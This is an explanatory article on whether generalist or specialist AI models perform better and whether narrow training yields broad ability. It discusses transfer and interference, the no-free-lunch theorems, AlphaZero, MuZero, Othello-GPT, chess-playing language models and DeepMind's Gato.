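# Generalist and specialist AI models, and whether narrow training yields general capability

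## What generalist and specialist models are, and how training on one task affects another

A generalist model is one set of trained weights that performs tasks in many domains. A specialist model is trained or tuned for a single domain or task. For example, a chatbot that drafts contracts, debugs code and explains chemistry is a generalist, while a program that only plays chess is a specialist. Researchers disagree about which kind performs better, and about whether a model trained on only one task can become good at others. The answers matter to engineers deciding how to spend a budget, and to policymakers, because a rule that halted general-purpose training but let domain-specific models continue would work only if those models stayed narrow.

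### Training a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The input, whether text, an image or a board position, enters as a list of numbers and passes through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the strengths of the connections between neurons, and they store whatever the network has learned.

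Training sets a model's weights, which start out random, so the first outputs are noise. A formula called the loss measures how wrong an output is, and an algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss. It makes all those changes at once and moves on to the next batch of examples. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is 1.39; if it was 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Unless the designers reserve separate parts of the network for different tasks, examples from every task adjust the same weights.

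The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from an enormous, varied collection of data, and the result is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate a smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts without an answer to copy, a person or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

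*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then on long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine days, including several runs of each.

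So it matters at which stage of training a "mathematics model" became specialized. Ettinger and colleagues also made a version by applying reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, directly to the base model. Although this version was rewarded only for mathematics, its base model had already been trained on trillions of tokens covering a wide range of subjects. Only a model trained from random weights on a single domain shows what narrow data can do by itself. Distillation, which trains a student model on a stronger teacher's outputs, makes the effect of narrow data even harder to isolate, because a student trained on one domain may be copying answers that only a broadly trained teacher could have produced.

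### Breadth of data and breadth of ability

"Generalist" can describe the breadth of a model's training data or the range of tasks it can do. The two usually go together, but not always. A transcription model might train on recordings about every subject and still only transcribe speech. A model trained only on DNA might help with dozens of problems in biology.

Official definitions mostly rest on what a model can do. Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, which Open Future (2025) reproduces, defines general-purpose models by their competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and mentions large training data only as typical of such models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the European Commission looks for more than 10²³ arithmetic operations of training and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. It excludes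 models that only transcribe speech, forecast weather or play games, even if their training exceeds that threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader definition that includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to many other tasks. Under the Commission's test, AlphaFold 3 would most likely be a specialist.

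Much of that disagreement is about whether ability means what a model does now or what it could learn to do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort the competing definitions of artificial general intelligence. General capability, in the stricter sense, means doing well in many domains, including some that the model's training did not target. A model that needs more training for each new domain is adaptable, which is a weaker property.

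Arguments about generalists also tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether a single broad model beats specialists at their own tasks, which a comparison on those tasks can answer. The second is whether broad ability requires broad training data; a single broadly capable model trained on narrow data would show that it does not. The third is whether narrow training can produce broad ability, including when it is applied to a broad base model. Suppose reinforcement learning on mathematics makes a base model better at law. Narrow training has then improved performance outside its own domain, but broad data may still have been indispensable, because pretraining supplied everything the model knew about law. A chess engine that beats every chatbot at chess answers only the first question, and only for chess.

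### Transfer and interference

Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. It is positive if it improves performance and negative if it harms it. Interference is the drop in performance on a task that occurs because the task shares a model's limited capacity with others. To see how the two combine, consider a hypothetical team that wants to translate Breton and French into English. It has 10,000 example sentences for Breton and 10 million for French, and it can train either a separate network for each language or one network of the same size for both. The scores are the percentage of sentences translated acceptably.

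| Language | Own network | Gain from the other language's data | Interference | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breton | 50 | +20 | −2 | 68 |
| French | 90 | +1 | −4 | 87 |

Ten thousand Breton sentences are too few to teach a network to write fluent English, and the French data make up the shortfall. The Breton data do little to improve translation from French and take up some of the network's capacity. The net transfer is +18 points for Breton and −3 for French. The average rises from 70 to 77.5, but the combined model is worse for a customer who only needs French.

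Real translation systems show the same pattern. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) reports that training one model on many languages helps languages with little data but hurts those with plenty, though *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020) found that multilingual training can also hurt languages with little data.

Some papers, such as *Sharing to learn and learning to share* (2021), treat negative transfer and interference as the same thing. Distinguishing them is more useful because it shows how a larger network helps. In the experiments in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021), greater capacity reduced interference and increased positive transfer, with diminishing returns on both. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) similarly shows in theory that interference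 is destructive when the shared part of the network is too small and vanishes when it is large enough. But a very large network can have room to handle each task separately, and then the tasks may neither hurt nor help each other.

How closely the tasks are related matters as much as size. In *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), related tasks reuse the same stored information, while weakly related ones compete for space. The paper derives an exact rule for when to split tasks into groups. The gain from splitting equals the interference avoided minus the shared information lost. If we apply this rule loosely to the table, separate networks avoid 6 points of interference but lose 21 points of help, so sharing is 15 points better in total. If the tasks were Breton and protein folding instead of Breton and French, the help lost would probably be close to zero.

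*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem about the ideal case of unlimited capacity. It defines a model's excess loss as the gap between the best predictions its internal representation allows and the best that full information would allow. A generalist with zero excess loss on the whole mixture of tasks also has zero on each task, so it matches every specialist at the specialist's own task. This is because its representation keeps every distinction that any of the tasks requires. A specialist may merge two states of the world that its own task doesn't require it to distinguish, and it then does worse on any task that does. No real model reaches zero excess loss, but the theorem implies that any advantage a specialist has must come from limits on capacity, data or training, rather than from specialising itself.

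### What a fair comparison holds equal

In the invented example, the French specialist beats the generalist by 90 to 87, but the team that builds specialists stores two networks and the team that shares stores one. If the shared network were doubled in size to match the specialists' total, it might score 91 on French and beat the original specialist. If the French specialist were also doubled, it might score 92 and lead again. All of these scores can be correct because they come from networks of different sizes.

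*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reported a similar result for two computer vision tasks. Several shared networks beat the single-task ones at estimating distances in a picture, but none did at labelling which kind of object each pixel belongs to. The shared networks had about half as many parameters, so they may still be preferable when memory matters.

The ranking changes again when total training is equal. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) pretrained one model on D tokens of mixed text, copied it K times and trained each copy on its own cluster of documents for a further D′ tokens. They compared the copies with a single model trained on the same total, D + K × D′. With 16 clusters and a large training budget, the single model needed up to 50 times as much data to match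 the specialists. However, the specialists also had 16 times as many stored parameters, although only one copy runs on any given document. With small training budgets, splitting did not help, and larger models needed more shared training before it did. We would expect this if the specialists do better mostly because each has less varied text to fit into its parameters.

A smaller experiment by Seto and colleagues isolates how tasks compete for a network's capacity. They trained a network with 12.9 million parameters to memorise two phone books of 80,000 random entries each. When the books were identical, more joint training was always better. When the books overlapped by half or not at all, and the training budget was tight, accuracy peaked with 20 to 40 percent of the budget spent on joint training. More joint training than that lowered accuracy, because one network did not have the capacity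 to memorise both books.

A fair comparison of a generalist and a specialist should also match their training data on the task. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large scientific generalist with Biology-Instruction, a specialist trained on the same underlying biological data. On predicting protein fluorescence, the generalist scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. The generalist's developers credit a synergy between general and specialised ability. They may be right, but the generalist was also far larger, and they had rewritten its biological data in more fluent prose, so the result cannot separate the effect of breadth from that of size or wording. Supporting their explanation would require a comparison with a specialist of the same size. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a language model trained only on 60,000 synthetic examples from one branch of shaft engineering,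 and concedes that it lacks a comparison with a general model of similar size fine-tuned on the same examples. The model may well do its job, but it is still unknown whether it gains anything from being trained on nothing else.

Tuning effort is the easiest condition to neglect. Every training run depends on settings such as the size of each weight change, and finding good ones takes many trials. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared elaborate methods for training on several tasks at once with simply adding up the tasks' losses. The simple sum, with standard stabilising techniques, did as well or better. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached much the same conclusion and warns that researchers can unknowingly create the illusion of a large gain by under-tuning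 the rival method. Both papers compare training methods, but the warning also applies to any comparison in which the team behind one model prepares its rival.

An experiment comparing a generalist with a specialist cannot hold everything equal. If both models see the same examples of the task, the generalist also sees other data and usually uses more compute. If both see the same total amount of data, the generalist trains on fewer examples of the task. Researchers studying transfer want models of equal size with equal data on the task, while someone deciding which model to deploy cares about total cost.

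### The no-free-lunch theorem

Advocates of specialised systems often appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems of the 1990s. Wolpert (2020), who helped establish them, reviews them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* They show that every learning algorithm performs equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. For yes-or-no classification, the average accuracy on unseen examples is exactly 50 percent. For instance, three unseen examples have eight possible sets of labels. Each of an algorithm's three answers is right in four of the eight cases, so the algorithm averages one and a half correct answers out of three. An algorithm that beats chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others.

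Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, base part of their case for specialists on this result. They add that finite energy spread over an unlimited number of tasks leaves almost nothing for each. They argue that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will not match a protein specialist at proteins unless it specialises internally, for instance by routing each task to its own part of the network. They accept the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain, but hold that a system can benefit from concentrating on proteins without having built-in knowledge of them.

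The point about finite energy is serious. It restates the interference argument, which is stronger when the tasks have less in common. The theorem doesn't strengthen it, because the theorem averages evenly over all possible problems. Almost all of those have no pattern, so the training examples carry no information about the unseen ones. If real problems were like that, the protein specialist would do no better than chance at proteins either.

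Real problems are a tiny and unusual subset of all possible problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, use a sharpened version of the theorem for search problems. It shows that all algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely problems only if every reshuffling of a problem's outputs among its inputs gives another problem in the set. The problems people care about are unlikely to form such a set. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue from compression. Fewer than one in a million random strings of bits can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string, yet real datasets compress heavily. Very different datasets also seem to share some structure. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, such as advertising clicks and airline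 delays, into images and fed them to a small network of a type designed for photographs. The network generalised well, even though the images looked nothing like photographs.

LeCun has debated this publicly with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in an exchange The Decoder covered in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the problems it learns from, but argued that the same system can still be general in what it can learn, given enough time, memory and data. His claim is about what a system can learn in principle, not how a particular trained network would perform against a specialist.

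Wolpert also cautions the generalist side that the uneven distribution of real problems does not, by itself, establish which algorithm to use on them. An algorithm performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is applied to, and experiments are needed to find out how well a given network is aligned with a given set of tasks.

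## Board games: one general learning method, many narrow models

Board games suit such experiments because the rules are exact, the winner is clear, and a program can play millions of games against itself. They are also the first examples in Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which people often cite in favour of general models.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation" win in the long run, and by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build their own understanding of a domain into a program get a quick improvement, but then progress stalls. A simpler method that can use more computing power keeps improving and eventually overtakes theirs. He calls the lesson bitter because the approach that lost was the one researchers preferred.

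In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through possible moves. This dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. About 20 years later, Go programs also beat the best human players through search, and they had learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition sponsored in the 1970s by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical models beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks that assume far less about what a picture contains now perform much better.

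All of these winners were specialists. Deep Blue could not play Go, and a speech recogniser cannot label photographs. Only the methods were general, and Sutton singles out two of them, search and learning. He wants programmers to build in ways of making discoveries rather than the discoveries themselves, but he doesn't argue that one network should do many jobs.

DeepMind's 2022 paper on Gato, a single network trained on hundreds of tasks, took that further step by restating the lesson as a tendency for generic *models* to overtake specialised ones. This version depends on the extra premise that training on many domains is a better use of computation than training on one. That may well be true where a domain has little data of its own, like Breton in the translation example, but it needs evidence beyond Sutton's examples, which don't support it.

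### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero fits Sutton's lesson almost perfectly but does not support the extra premise. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. These estimates are worthless at first, but Monte Carlo tree search improves on them. Before each training move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, favouring moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that lead to promising positions or that the search has rarely explored.

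Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 2 percent, but the search spends 60 percent of its visits on that move because the resulting positions look good. Training then pushes the 2 percent up towards 60. It also pushes the network's value estimate towards the result of the game. The loss is (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty for large weights, where p and v are the network's move probabilities and value estimate, π is the search's move probabilities, and z is the game's result. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better targets, all without any human games.

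DeepMind's *AlphaZero* reports that in its final tests the program won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. It also won 91.2 percent of its games against Elmo, a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. DeepMind's previous program, AlphaGo Zero, had exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important. The designers left this out of AlphaZero because chess has no such symmetry, but AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training.

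AlphaZero used the same algorithm, with nearly identical settings, for all three games. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong, which is right about the algorithm. But Silver and colleagues trained "a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game", each from random weights, and the networks had different inputs and outputs. Each network's input represented the board as a stack of grids, or planes, with one plane marking the player's pawns, for example, and another the opponent's.

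| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 |
| Input planes | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the output can express | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |

The chess network could not take a Go board as input, so it could not play Go. The experiment shows that mastering all three games did not require a single shared network, but it did not test whether such a network could have mastered them. The program could also generate as many chess games as it needed, so it did not need data from Go to make up for a shortage.

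AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out where each hypothetical move leads. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced its successor, MuZero, which replaces those rules with a learned substitute. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a proposed move and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts good moves and the likely outcome, and the search runs entirely on these predictions. Training only requires the predicted moves, rewards and outcomes to be accurate, up to five steps ahead, so the hidden state need not resemble the board.

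MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a record on 57 Atari video games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester 100, its median Atari score was 2,041. However, it scored no points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester averaged 4,753. Schrittwieser and colleagues list the hardware for each game separately, with 1,016 of Google's AI chips for each board game and 40 for each Atari game. The sixty games therefore required sixty training runs. The method was more general than before, but each trained model was just as narrow, since the network that played Ms. Pac-Man could not draw on anything another had learned from Pong.

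### A chess player that does not search

Both programs search before they move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could play without searching. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, only on chess. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, an online chess site, and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of continuous computation. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating.

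Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a 400-point lead implies an expected score of about 91 percent. In fast games on Lichess, the network reached 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: humans resign lost positions while programs play on, programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Stockfish, running under the same conditions as when it labelled the training data, reached 2713 against programs. By the Elo formula, the network's expected score against Stockfish would be about 8 percent.

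Memorisation cannot explain the network's strength. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33 percent of their starting positions were in the training data. The claim that it plays without search needs a small qualification. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network rates many moves about equally and can fail to finish the game. When its top five moves all rated above 99 percent, Ruoss and colleagues checked them with Stockfish and used the move it chose.

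The result shows that a model's architecture does not determine its breadth. A transformer can be the basis of a broad language model, but one trained only on chess data becomes a chess specialist. This model was also trained by distillation, and Ruoss and colleagues argue that a student of this kind is unlikely to go far beyond its teacher, which limits the risk of unexpected new abilities. Models trained by self-play have no teacher to limit them in this way.

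Chess engines still benefit from human design. Ruoss and colleagues note that transformers of similar size from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero, outperform theirs with less computation because of adaptations specific to chess. According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), the strongest engine was Stockfish 17, which combines classical search and handcrafted evaluation with a neural network. AlphaZero's victory over the 2016 Stockfish showed that learning could beat handcrafted knowledge, but Stockfish then became stronger when its developers added learning to that knowledge. Chess therefore supports only a moderate version of Sutton's lesson.

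### The board inside Othello-GPT

A narrow model may still learn a great deal about its domain. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip the opposing discs they trap. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, from random weights to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of moves so far, each represented by one of 60 tokens for the squares where a player can place a disc. It received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares were neighbours.

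After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, down from 93.29 percent before. Li and colleagues then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was 0.02 percent, so the network could not have been relying only on memorized games.

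Li and colleagues used probes to find out what the network was doing instead. A probe is a separate classifier that makes predictions from a network's activations, the numbers its neurons output while processing an input. Here, the probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. If a probe succeeds on games it was not trained on, the activations must contain information about the board. But a flexible probe might compute some of the answer by itself, so they also ran it on an untrained network. It misclassified 26.2 percent of squares using the untrained network's activations, but only 1.7 percent using those from the same layer of the trained network.

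A simpler probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was also tested, and its error never fell below 20 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) corrected this conclusion by showing that the simpler kind of probe works if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The network encodes each disc relative to the player whose turn it is, so the colour that counts as "mine" changes with every move. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the board layout.

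Information can be present in a network without affecting its output. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe read one square differently, then let the network continue. If the network was using its representation of the board, it should now predict moves that were legal on the altered board. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions on the same altered boards. The method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06 errors.

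Narrow training can therefore produce a real model of a world, but Othello-GPT's world is a board of 64 squares. Every token it can read or produce is a square on that board, so it cannot receive a question about anything else. Reinforcement learning on games may improve a pretrained language model's reasoning in other subjects, but Othello-GPT had no pretraining. If a network learns to represent whatever process generates its data, the breadth of what it learns should depend on that process, which for random Othello games consists of a board and a few rules.

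### How language models play chess

General language models have been trained on many chess games and much writing about chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tests more than 50 of them, with each model playing by choosing actions within a conversation. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its low effort setting, reached only 758 Elo against chess engines. That result dates from December 2025, and general models have improved so quickly since then that it should not be used to judge current ones.

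The format may explain part of the low score. In the tests by Ruoss and colleagues, an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess. It also solved 66.5 percent of the puzzles, compared with 56.1 percent for AlphaZero's move-choosing network without search. That model continues a text instead of answering in a chat, so it can take the record of a chess game and continue it with the next move. Willison (2024) relays a theory from the blogger Dynomight that presenting the game as a chat makes play much worse.

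*Generalization or Memorization* (2026) describes several small language models that researchers tuned for chess. ChessGPT, with 3 billion parameters, solved about 71.4 percent of a set of mate-in-one puzzles. ChessLLM, also with 3 billion parameters, could play complete games and reached an Elo rating of 1530. For C1-4B, researchers fine-tuned a general model on puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for finding Stockfish's preferred move. All three started from broadly pretrained models.

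| Player | Training | Parameters | Elo | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | Handcrafted search with a chess network | n/a | 2713 | Programs on Lichess |
| Chess transformer | Chess only | 270 million | 2299 | Programs on Lichess |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Broad text | Undisclosed | 1755 | Programs on Lichess |
| ChessLLM | Broad text, then chess | 3 billion | 1530 | Stockfish's weakest levels |
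| o3 (low) | Broad data | Undisclosed | 758 | Engines in *LLM CHESS* |

Only the first three ratings share a scale. ChessLLM's rating came from matches where it faced weak opponents and could sample ten answers, so its lead over o3 suggests that tuning helps but doesn't show how much. The gap between the chess transformer and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is more reliable and implies that the general model would score about 4 percent against the specialist.

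### Competing readings of the lesson

In *When Smaller Models Win*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Rosenblat (2026) cites chess as evidence that the best tool is often not the most general one. He points out that most of a language model's parameters and training go towards abilities that are useless for chess. A developer who runs a small model can also block illegal moves before the model outputs them, which is hard to do through a company's chatbot service.

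The chess ratings support his view. They don't count against Sutton, though, because AlphaZero and the chess transformer also owe their strength to large amounts of computation. Chess also suits specialists unusually well, because self-play supplies unlimited data, the rules score every game exactly, and no fact from outside the game matters. Drafting a contract has none of these advantages, so a specialist's victory at chess is weak evidence about whether a specialist would beat a generalist at drafting contracts.

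Sutton has become a critic of language models. By 2025 he was arguing that they cannot learn on the job, because their learning happens during training, before anyone uses them. He expects new architectures that learn continuously from experience to make language models obsolete. In 2026 he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way.

Defenders of language models can reply that these models are exactly what he recommended in his essay, since nobody writes grammar or facts into them by hand and they improve with more computation. But their training text is largely a record of what people have already discovered, whereas AlphaZero produced its own experience and passed Stockfish after four hours of training. It could do so because a computer can play a game of chess in seconds and the rules determine who won. Most real work takes longer, and its results are harder to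 score.

Sutton wants to make the ability to keep learning general, but his alternative also leaves open whether a model should be broad or narrow, since an agent that only ever played chess would presumably know little else.

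## Gato: one network trained on 604 tasks

AlphaZero and MuZero reused one algorithm to train many networks. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes this from reusing the trained weights. DeepMind tried reusing weights in May 2022 with Gato, a single transformer that uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues describe how they built Gato and what happened when they left out parts of its training data.

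### Turning everything into one sequence

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, so the designers needed a way to write text, pictures and movements in a single line. They used a different conversion for each:

- Text becomes word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- An image becomes a row of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A small network converts each patch directly into the kind of list of numbers that the transformer uses for its other tokens.
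- A button press is already a whole number, and it keeps a value between 0 and 1,023.
- A continuous quantity, such as the torque at a robot's joint, goes on a scale from −1 to 1. The designers cut this scale into 1,024 equal bins and numbered them from 32,000 to 33,023.

A torque of 0.5, for example, falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. Button presses share some token numbers with word pieces, so the network has to use context to distinguish them.

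Each step of an episode consists of the agent's observation, a separator and its action. Gato splits each Atari image into 20 patches, one token each, so with the separator and one button press a step takes 22 tokens. Gato can process 1,024 tokens at once, or about 46 steps of an Atari game.

This scheme is only partly general, because someone still has to decide how to turn each new kind of action into tokens. *Game-TARS* (2025) makes this criticism of Gato and presents a later game-playing agent that looks at the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, so it has the same set of actions in every game.

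### The masked loss and the prompt

Gato learns to predict the next token, as a language model does, but only some of the tokens count. For one sequence the loss is

L = −Σ mₗ log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

where sₗ is the token at position l and p is the probability the network gave it after reading everything before it. The mask, mₗ, is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. In an Atari game, then, only one token in 22 contributes to the loss. The network still reads the picture, since it needs the picture to predict the button, but it pays no penalty for failing to predict what the next picture will look like.

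Gato learns control purely by imitating recorded behaviour, so this formula contains no game score or reward. Reed and colleagues found it best to keep only episodes that earned at least 80 percent of the reward the recorded expert could sustain.

Many tasks look alike at the start, which is a problem for imitation. A simulated arm that should open a drawer may have the same joints, sensors and controls as one that should press a button. Reed and colleagues used prompts, an idea borrowed from language models, instead of giving every task a label. They began a quarter of the training sequences with a piece of another episode of the same task. Half of these pieces came from the end of the episode, where the finished result is visible, and the rest came from random points.

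The operator starts Gato with a successful demonstration of a task. The environment then supplies its first observation, and Gato produces an action one token at a time. A program converts the tokens into a button press or a set of torques, and the next observation is added to the sequence. The demonstration shows which of the tasks it learned in training Gato should perform. Reed and colleagues did not get Gato to learn a new task from a prompt, because an informative demonstration would not fit in its 1,024-token context.

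The full model has 1.18 billion parameters, which was small for 2022. The designers kept it that small so that it could control a real robot in real time. Training took about four days on 256 of Google's AI chips.

### What the 604 tasks were

Of the 604 tasks, 596 were control tasks, and about 85 percent of the training sequences came from them. The other eight were collections of text and captioned or annotated images, which supplied the remaining 15 percent or so. Gato was therefore mostly a control model with some training on text, and its conversation was correspondingly weak. Reed and colleagues describe its replies as often superficial or factually wrong.

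The number 604 also overstates the variety. DM Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments, supplied 254 of the tasks. Eighteen of its levels generate a new map for every episode. Nearly all the rest are handcrafted, and each uses almost the same map every time, with changes mainly in details such as wall colour and lighting. A further 51 tasks were standard Atari games, and 45 came from Meta-World, in which a simulated arm handles objects on a table.

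### How well Gato performed

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on each control task using a scale where 0 matches random play and 100 matches the expert whose behaviour Gato had imitated. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, including 44 of the 45 Meta-World tasks but only 21 of the 30 tasks in a standard suite of simulated bodies such as walkers and swimmers. On the hardest level of BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid of rooms, Gato scored 75 percent. Two published systems trained on that level alone, with a million demonstrations, scored 77 and 90 percent.

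Half of an expert's score is a modest standard, and its usefulness depends on the task. The robot results are easier to interpret. Gato had learned several hundred tasks, yet it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes with a real robot arm about as well as a specialist trained by imitation only to stack blocks. Gato succeeded 50.2 percent of the time and the specialist 49 percent.

Atari was much less favourable. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of the 51 games. Reed and colleagues then trained a second model with the same architecture and the same 1.18 billion parameters on Atari alone, and it beat the average human on 44. On the remaining seven games, the experts that had produced the recordings were themselves below human level, so the Atari model did as well as its data allowed. (It was still fairly broad, since one network played all 51 games.)

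This is close to the fair comparison that most studies lack, with size, architecture and source of data all equal, and the broad model lost on 21 games. The amount of Atari training differed, though. The 51 games had a weight of 9.5 percent in Gato's training mixture, so an Atari-only model trained for as long would have seen about ten times as much Atari data. But Gato processed about 524 billion tokens in training, and the Atari recordings contained only 1.26 billion, so it went through them about 40 times. Too little Atari training is therefore probably not the whole explanation, and interference very likely accounts for part of the gap.

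Reed and colleagues concluded that a larger Gato might close the gap. They trained versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and after the same number of training tokens the larger ones scored clearly higher across the tasks. Results from three sizes show a trend but not where the improvement stops, and later findings are mixed. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) tested a related transformer on large sets of control tasks and found no meaningful gain beyond 20 million parameters. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) compared one network that learned to predict how 26 Atari games respond to a player's actions with 26 single-game networks. The shared network did worse because of negative transfer, but making it bigger never made it perform worse,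 and its varied data protected it from overfitting to any one game.

### Learning a task that was left out

Reed and colleagues also tested whether training on many tasks helps a model learn a new one, since performance on the 604 training tasks gives little evidence of this. They removed four tasks from the training data, pretrained new models and then fine-tuned them on a limited number of demonstrations of each removed task. Because this required training many models, they used the 364-million-parameter version. They compared four starting points: pretraining on all the remaining data, pretraining only on data from the removed task's domain, pretraining only on text and images, and random weights with no pretraining.

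| Missing task | Everything, against own domain only | Text and images only, against no pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swing a pole upright from a moving cart) | Better | No benefit |
| Assembly (Meta-World) | Slightly better | Worse |
| Gathering apples (DM Lab) | No difference | Better |
| Boxing (Atari) | No benefit from either | Worse |

Cartpole and assembly are the best evidence for broad training, because data from other domains helped beyond what data from the task's own domain did. On the DM Lab task, data from the same domain already brought the model close to the maximum reward, so the task couldn't show whether broader data helps. In boxing, the model that started from random weights did better than any of the pretrained ones. Reed and colleagues suspect this is because the game looks too different from everything else in the data.

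The text and image results fit the idea that transfer depends on shared structure. DM Lab agents see fairly natural-looking scenes, so a network can reuse some of what it learned from captioning photographs. The assembly task gives the network only numbers, such as positions and angles, and the earlier training hurt its performance on that task.

None of the four tasks was very far from the training data. The fully pretrained model had been trained on 45 other Meta-World tasks and 254 other DM Lab levels, and it still needed fine-tuning. So the experiment measured how fast a broadly trained model adapts to a task similar to those it was trained on. It gives no reason to expect that Gato could do a new kind of task.

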